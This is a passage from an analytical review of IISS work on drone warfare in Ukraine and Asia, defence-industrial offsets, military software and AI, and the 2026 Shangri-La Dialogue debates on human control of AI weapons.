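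The contest over radio links moves faster still, and a fix sometimes appears within days of a new jammer. New software can keep a model useful for a while, but once its hardware reaches its limits, the army replaces the model. Operators have also found ways round jamming, such as relaying the signal through a second drone or mounting a Starlink satellite terminal on a heavy one. Because the two sides often use the same frequencies, units that jam the enemy also knock out their own drones.

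Ukraine and Russia have organised drone production differently. In Ukraine, start-ups, volunteers, charities, state bodies and established firms all build drones, and only about 10% of the companies now making UAVs worked in that or a related field before 2022. The industry is inventive, but its drones are less standardised and vary more in quality. Russia's industry is more centralised and under tighter state control, so it can scale up a design faster. Ukrainians think centralisation holds back new ideas, but Russia can copy Ukrainian ones and has more money for experiments, including the fibre-optic drones. Both countries rely on cheap foreign motors, batteries and electronics. Sanctions restrict what Russia can buy and China restricts some direct exports to Ukraine, so both use middlemen and try to make more parts at home.

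The notes to this comparison cite interviews with Ukrainian officials and industry representatives, all from 2024. The interviewees are well placed to describe Ukrainian workshops, but they have a stake in how Russian factories are portrayed. The industry also changes quickly, so these two-year-old interviews may be out of date.

### Have drones frozen the front line?

The dossier's central debate is about what other countries should learn from this. Some of the observers it cites believe that cheap drones have permanently changed land warfare. With so many cameras overhead, an army can't secretly gather the force it needs to break through a defended line. If it tries anyway, its armoured vehicles face a far larger number of drones. Russia has mostly stopped massing armour and instead sends small groups of infantry, raiders on motorcycles and "turtle tanks" covered with improvised protection,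 but none of these has restored much movement. These observers compare the situation to the early First World War, when firepower had advanced faster than mobility. They think the tank can no longer survive, and that artillery and crewed aircraft may struggle to justify their cost.

Later evidence supports part of this. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, whose author visited Ukraine in October 2025, describes a belt 15 kilometres deep in which vehicle movement is "difficult to impossible". Infantry walk 10 to 15 kilometres to reach their positions, and a single gun or armoured vehicle can face dozens of attacks a day.

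Sceptics argue that the public evidence is skewed, because videos of a cheap drone destroying a tank go viral while misses are rarely posted. FPV operators complain of low hit rates, small warheads, bad weather and jamming, and say that accurate artillery would often be faster, cheaper and more effective if they had the shells. Planners of long-range strikes likewise compare one-way attack UAVs unfavourably with cruise missiles, saying that the UAVs carry little explosive, can't break hardened targets and mostly fail to reach them.

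The sceptics also note that small drones multiplied only after both armies had dug in, so drones may have reinforced a stalemate that already existed. Ukraine's surprise advance into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 showed that movement was still possible, although Ukraine could not hold the ground. Some also blame the stalemate on rigid habits that both armies inherited from the Soviet Union, and doubt that NATO forces, which train for mobility, would fight the same way. New defences such as lasers, automated gun turrets and interceptor drones may yet restore some of attackers' freedom to move.

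The sourcing on this side is thin in places. The authors cite one essay by Jakub Jajcay, who fought in Ukraine, for the complaints of FPV operators, one Ukrainian official for those of the long-range planners, and one volunteer drone operator for the point about NATO's culture. The timing argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the weapon.

Still, drones may now be keeping the front from moving, even if trenches, mines and exhausted armies first halted it. The belt that CSIS describes suggests something like this. The casualty figures don't settle the question, because the drones' share of the killing reflects what was available as well as what works best. Ukraine turned to FPV drones partly because it was short of artillery shells, according to the dossier.

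The IISS's best evidence against copying Ukraine wholesale comes from two operations a few weeks apart in 2025. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks inside Russia to destroy strategic bombers at airfields its crewed aircraft could not reach. When Israel attacked Iran, it used similar drones against air defences to clear the way for its crewed aircraft. Israel's example is probably more relevant to a country with a strong air force, and it gives no reason to give up crewed aircraft.

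The IISS mostly sides with the sceptics. It rejects the war as a template for other wars and expects crewed aircraft to remain. But it calls the usefulness of uncrewed systems "no longer in question" and expects FPV and one-way attack drones to spread.

### How autonomous are the drones?

Barrie and colleagues counted at least 20 countries with armed UAVs in 2021, and these were flown by people. Their paper, which came out of an IISS seminar held that June, defined a lethal autonomous weapon narrowly. Such a weapon must carry out its mission in a complex environment with no human help after launch, guided only by general orders given beforehand. It must find targets, judge whether they are legitimate, and be able to call off an attack, for example if the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. The analysts wrote that such systems might exist "one day".

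A weapon can do much of this without meeting the definition. For example, a drone may recognise a tank and steer itself into it after jamming has cut its radio link. It makes the last decision alone but cannot weigh civilian harm. Much of the progress since 2021 has been of this kind. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian software, designed for many different drones, that recognises targets and guides the final approach. The dossier's Middle East chapter, the IISS's *Uninhabited Middle East*, mentions an Iranian-made Shahed that was reported in 2025 to carry an NVIDIA computer for processing images.

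The dossier is cautious about swarms, in which many drones coordinate among themselves. Ukrainian officials told the IISS that autonomous swarms were unlikely soon because neither the software nor the hardware was ready. But the dossier also lists signs that parts of the technology have arrived. Russian Geran-2s (the local copy of the Shahed) and Gerbera decoys have carried Chinese modems that could let them pass messages to each other. In one attack, several Russian V2U drones circled together before striking, and the wreckage had brightly coloured wing markings, perhaps so that the drones could see one another. The dossier treats this evidence as suggestive. It is equally careful about Ukraine's GOGOL-M, a drone that carries FPVs into range and, according to unconfirmed claims, can pick out and attack targets by itself.

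Some of that caution may be out of date, since the officials' doubts date from 2024. On 12 June 2026 Small Wars Journal ran the headline "Line Crossed? Fully Autonomous Drones Kill Russian Soldiers". Writing for the Hudson Institute after the dossier came out, also in 2026, Kasapoğlu describes a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms", though the phrase refers to the whole chain of sensors, data and commanders as well as the drones.

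A drone that kills without an operator is not necessarily part of a swarm, so the officials could still be right about swarms. Such a killing would not necessarily meet the 2021 definition either, since "fully autonomous" could describe a machine that attacks anything resembling a soldier within a set area. That machine would worry lawyers more because, unlike the one the IISS defined, it would not have to determine when to stop.

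### Asia buys large drones

An FPV drone's short range is enough on Ukraine's land front, but distances in Asia are far greater and much of the potential battlefield is sea. The dossier's Indo-Pacific chapter covers Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and Pakistan, and finds that all six give priority to large UAVs that can fly for many hours and watch wide areas.

Australia has received three of the four MQ-4C Tritons it ordered for maritime surveillance, and the last should arrive in 2028. Japan has set aside 1 trillion yen ($7.6 billion) for uncrewed systems between 2023 and 2027, about 2% of its defence build-up plan, but has said little about which models it will buy or how many. South Korea is pairing drones with crewed aircraft and vehicles, partly because falling birth rates are leaving it short of soldiers. Taiwan expects to face a much larger attacker and gives more priority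 to cheap weapons. Press reports cited in the dossier's notes say it moved in late 2024 to buy 1,000 attack drones from the United States. India and Pakistan used drones against each other during their four-day conflict in May 2025, after which Indian analysts called constant surveillance "non-negotiable".

The dossier also finds that large, slow UAVs proved easy targets in Ukraine for even modest ground-based air defences, which raises doubts about these purchases. It argues that such aircraft remain useful in peacetime and can watch from further away in war, with some loss of coverage or picture quality. That argument is reasonable for tracking Chinese ships around disputed islands but less reassuring for a war over Taiwan. The dossier suggests that some governments' interest in stealthier designs may show that they recognise this problem.

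The region also faces the question of whether to treat long-range attack drones as aircraft or as missiles. Nelson and Hammes considered the spread of drones and cruise missiles together in an earlier paper. That pairing looks sensible now, because the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that better guidance and engines are steadily making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. A state that can't afford many cruise missiles may be able to afford these drones.

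The IISS's work is thinnest on Southeast Asia, where it holds the Dialogue. The drone chapter in the 2025 Regional Security Assessment called the region's UAV capabilities rudimentary. The dossier, published ten months later, lists the recent fighting between Cambodia and Thailand among the Indo-Pacific's problems, but none of the six countries it examines is in Southeast Asia. Most Southeast Asian countries' immediate need is probably to know whose ships are in their waters. A handful of long-endurance surveillance UAVs would help with that far more than thousands of FPV drones, and *The Military Balance* is well suited to counting such UAVs.

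## What does the IISS say about military AI and defence-industrial competition?

A Southeast Asian government that wants more surveillance drones will probably have to buy them abroad, as it does most of its submarines, combat aircraft and missiles. "Concerted Autonomy", the opening chapter of the 2025 Regional Security Assessment, describes how Asian states try to escape their dependence on foreign suppliers. The IISS has more solid material on this than on military AI, because defence contracts and budgets leave a public record, unlike much military software.

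### Self-reliance with foreign help

The analysts expect a "rising tide of defence-industrial partnerships", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Asia boosts weapons buys, military research as security outlook darkens* (2025). Governments believe they need more weapons because of the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, US-China rivalry, and disputes closer to home. They ultimately want to make their own weapons, but until they can, they are looking for foreign companies willing to teach them how.

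The usual method is an offset, a condition that the seller bring work or know-how to the buyer's country. A company might hire local workers to build components, or license a local firm to assemble the weapon. The buyer hopes its industry will progress to harder parts and eventually design whole weapons. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine peace efforts, Trump's 'coercive economic statecraft' tests Indo-Pacific stability* (2025) reported that many Southeast Asian states have written such conditions into their long-term modernisation plans. The IISS thinks this could give European firms, which have long offered offsets, an advantage over American ones. Companies from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are newer to the region but are also starting to gain business there.

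Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam increased their combined spending on procurement and research by $2.7 billion, or about 35%, between 2022 and 2024, to $10.5 billion. But the six countries spent an average of 1.5% of GDP on defence in 2024, a share that has barely changed in a decade, so the extra money presumably came from economic growth or from other parts of the defence budget.

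$10.5 billion shared among six countries is not much to support an arms industry. The IISS describes defence-industrial policy across the Asia-Pacific as highly protectionist, and if every government insists on local production, each factory produces few units at a high price. A shipyard that builds a few frigates and gets no more orders may lose the workers it trained.

India has got further, but its experience is not very encouraging. It spent two decades developing the BrahMos supersonic cruise missile with Russia and now fields it, but the first foreign customer, the Philippines, began receiving deliveries only in 2024. The analysts blame the lack of a clear export strategy. They also worry that Russia may put its ties with China ahead of work on a hypersonic version. It is too early to judge their other test case, the Global Combat Air Programme, in which Britain, Italy and Japan plan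 to build a fighter by 2035.

South Korea stands out in the region for its success in exporting arms. The IISS's *South Korea as a Rising Defence Exporter* (2025) traces this partly to the threat from North Korea, which gave Seoul a reason to keep developing more advanced systems. From the early 2000s, countries in Asia, Europe and the Middle East also needed to replace weapons that were decades old, and South Korea could supply replacements. In late 2024 the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean bought an American yard, Philly Shipyard, to enter the US naval market. Other countries may struggle to follow South Korea's example, because a government without a comparable threat next door would find it hard to justify so much steady spending.

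SIPRI reached a similar overall conclusion using a different method. It scored 12 Indo-Pacific jurisdictions on three indicators of self-reliance in arms production and found that the region's armed forces still depend on imported weapons, despite many governments' efforts to build up local industry.

The 2026 Dialogue showed the risks of that dependence. Malaysia's defence minister publicly complained that Norway had cancelled an export licence for missiles, and Mothership reported that the Norwegian minister apologised on the sidelines. Taiwan had approved a $14 billion purchase of American arms, but it stalled, ostensibly because of the war with Iran. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told allies to spend 3.5% of GDP on defence and promised "model" allies faster arms sales and closer industrial collaboration. Offsets help only a little against this kind of pressure, because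 local assembly still requires parts and permission from abroad.

### Why budgets are a poor guide to output

*The Military Balance 2026* put world defence spending in 2025 at $2.63 trillion. Such a total includes salaries, pensions, fuel and buildings as well as weapons. Converting every currency into dollars also understates what a country with low wages can buy at home.

Money set aside for weapons may not produce more of them for years. When a missile factory's order book is full, a new order mostly lengthens the queue or raises the price. To expand production, companies need machine tools, skilled workers and suppliers of specialised parts, and they hesitate to pay for these without long contracts. Germany has this problem. Its state secretary for defence, Nils Hilmer, told the 2026 Dialogue that the armed forces were finally getting the money they needed and now had to buy the right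 weapons in time. Hilmer saw the same shortage of capacity in Asia, according to DW.

According to DW, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), was the only speaker to question the arms build-up itself. "Where weapons are produced, weapons end up being used," Spoljaric said, and asked governments to consider the harm to people when they draw up their defence budgets.

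Software widens the gap between spending and output. By the end of 2022 the US Air Force had spent an extra $600 million on a programme to link its aircraft and command centres, without delivering anything to the programme's intended users. One obstacle was that its F-22 and F-35 fighters had incompatible data links, and the air force eventually dropped the F-22 from the programme. This example comes from *Software-defined Defence* (Soare, Singh and Nouwens, 2023), the closest the IISS has come to a general study of military AI.

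### Algorithms at war

No IISS study of military AI appears to be as broad as the institute's two cyber volumes, which cover 25 countries. Soare and colleagues cover five: China, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They examine military software as a whole and treat AI as its most demanding part.

Soare and colleagues argue that software increasingly determines what a weapon can do. Engineers can add a function in weeks or months by changing code, whereas a major hardware upgrade typically comes 12 to 16 years after a weapon enters service. But most military software sits inside equipment designed around it, so changing one often means modifying the other. They want armed forces to separate the two, so that the same program can run on many machines and any sensor can pass data to any weapon. The study gives 1,700 lines of avionics code for the F-22 and 24,000 for the F-35. Both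 figures are almost certainly missing three zeros, but this doesn't affect the fourteenfold increase that the analysts calculate from them.

The case for AI is that militaries collect more data than people can examine. A French CSO observation satellite takes more than 1,000 high-resolution pictures a day, and human analysts can examine at most 5% of them. American Predator and Reaper drones brought back 14 hours of video from a single mission, 99% of which went to waste before the Pentagon introduced Project Maven, its AI system for analysing intelligence, in 2017. An algorithm can search the rest, but only if the data reach it in a usable form, which all five countries struggled to achieve. In a 2019 NATO demonstration, German soldiers sent reconnaissance data over their personal mobile phones because their systems could not exchange data.

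Soare and colleagues judged that China's investment would narrow the West's military advantage. They also saw a gap opening between the United States, which had a plan for adopting this kind of software, and Europe, which had made only a small start. A narrower Western advantage is compatible with the institute's 2021 forecast that the United States would keep its lead in cyber power.

The study dates from February 2023, so it covers little of the AI that armed forces use now. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the American military used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages in its war on Iran, and predicts that AI agents that take actions themselves will come next. The study's diagnosis of bad data and incompatible systems is probably less dated than its comparison of countries.

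### Clouds and quantum security

Much of the institute's other work concerns what armed forces need before they can use AI. *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU* (2023) describes digitalisation as "not especially glamorous" but essential to target-recognition algorithms and autonomous systems.

A later IISS paper addresses part of this question in Asia by comparing four countries' use of cloud computing, in which a government rents storage and processing power from a provider's data centres. The countries are at very different stages. Japan is combining commercial and government systems, partly to work more easily with its allies. Singapore is developing a secure mixed system for defence and linking it to its wider plans for national resilience. The Philippines has only begun to adopt the cloud across government. Thailand uses Amazon Web Services (AWS) for policing while it builds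 its own capacity to protect sensitive data.

The paper's main advice is that states can keep control of their data through law, encryption and access rules while still using global providers. It also recommends training domestic experts, making it easy to share data with allies and preparing to move critical data in a crisis. This account comes from AWS's *How governments adopt the cloud for national security and defense in Asia-Pacific*. AWS supported the research, sells what the paper recommends and has sponsored the Dialogue. ThinkTankWeekly's *Cloud Adoption For National Security And Defence Purposes* (2026), a summary by an outside digest, gives more weight to the drawbacks of relying on a few dominant providers, especially American ones.

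The advice is sensible for secrecy, because encryption can stop a provider from reading a defence ministry's files. But the provider or its government could still suspend the service, which would leave the ministry in much the same position as Malaysia with its missiles. Backups elsewhere would help if the ministry had the staff and machines to run them.

Sharing data with allies carries risks that are part of the background to a chapter on quantum-security governance between Japan, South Korea and the United States in the IISS's *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment 2026* (2026). A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects military communications, and an adversary can copy encrypted messages today in the hope of decrypting them later. A secret held by three countries is only as safe as the weakest protection among them, so they have good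 reason to agree on standards.

### What speakers said about AI in 2026

The 2026 Dialogue had no session dedicated to AI, but Mothership found that the subject came up in almost every debate, with Hegseth's address as the exception. The Dutch defence minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), also did not mention AI in *Toespraak minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius tijdens de jaarlijkse Shangri-La Dialogue*, though she spoke about drones, cyberattacks and sea lanes. A year earlier, the then minister, Brekelmans (2025), warned in *Toespraak minister van Defensie Ruben Brekelmans Shangri-La* that AI without "meaningful human control" could become an unprecedented threat, because machines "do not hesitate".

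The fullest discussion came in the special session on threats to strategic stability. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, talked about the OODA loop, the cycle in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. According to Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026), he said that AI shortens this cycle until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough", and that people would then act irrationally and go to extremes.

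Soare and colleagues had made a similar observation, that people can't keep up with the data, but they treated speed as an advantage when setting out their concept. The two views are compatible, because deciding faster may help one side win an engagement but leaves less time to stop a war when both sides do it. For nuclear-armed neighbours such as India and Pakistan, losing that time matters far more than gaining the advantage. Zakria's part in their 2025 conflict gives the warning some weight, although the reported remarks include no example of AI rushing a decision in it.

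The Dialogue had taken up this worry about speed eight years before Zakria spoke. In 2018 it held its first special session on AI and cyberwarfare, chaired by the head of the IISS's cyber programme. Experts there urged governments to act before such threats outran their ability to respond in a crisis, according to Shephard's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*.

By 2026, speakers could cite examples from wars. General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, said that Ukrainians were already using AI to anticipate Russian attacks. He called it "a huge risk in escalation" but expected armed forces to use it anyway. Major General Meng Xiangqing, of China's National Defence University, said the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of the Iran war.

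The Pentagon has confirmed that "advanced AI tools" helped its forces sift data and make faster targeting decisions in a campaign of more than 13,000 strikes, as The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reported. That supports Meng's general point, but it doesn't establish how many targets the software chose or how carefully anyone checked them, which we would need to know to judge whether people were still in control.

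Meng wanted control over weapons to stay "firmly" in human hands, according to *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability* (Jiang, 2026). IISS researchers had discussed some of these issues in their 2021 paper on armed drones. But Zakria's point makes human control harder to define. An officer who has four seconds to approve a target is formally in charge but may in practice just be agreeing with the computer. A rule requiring human approval would therefore also have to specify how much time and information the person must have.

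ICRC president Spoljaric raised a more practical concern, telling the panel, "We don't know where the trigger is pulled." Red Cross staff need to reach whoever is directing an attack if they are to protect civilians and themselves, and Spoljaric said this had become harder in the 90 conflicts where they work. The point came from the ICRC's own operations, and there is no real equivalent in the IISS's writing on software and data. Spoljaric had already spoken in the Dialogue's 2024 special session on AI and future warfare, so the ICRC's view was familiar there.

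In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Singapore's defence minister described a "Regulation Paradox", in which governments may stifle innovation if they regulate too early but may find bad habits too entrenched to change if they wait (Chan, 2026). Chan said that no government wants an AI weapon it can't control, and that Singapore had worked with the Netherlands and South Korea to convene talks on military AI. Five months earlier, the IISS had described South Korea's part in such efforts and seen a commercial benefit in it, because a country that helps write the rules can also shape the market for its AI industry.

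Governments are reluctant to bind themselves, though Chan may well be right about what they want. In February 2026 the United States and China refused to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, according to ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*. Three months later in Singapore, Meng warned of a "rules vacuum" and supported a legally binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", which leaves China free to decide when that is.

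The 2026 Dialogue ended without any agreement on military AI. The same weekend, 17 countries launched voluntary principles for protecting undersea cables and pipelines. Cables are easier to agree on because all 17 countries depend on them and can promise to protect them without giving up a weapon.
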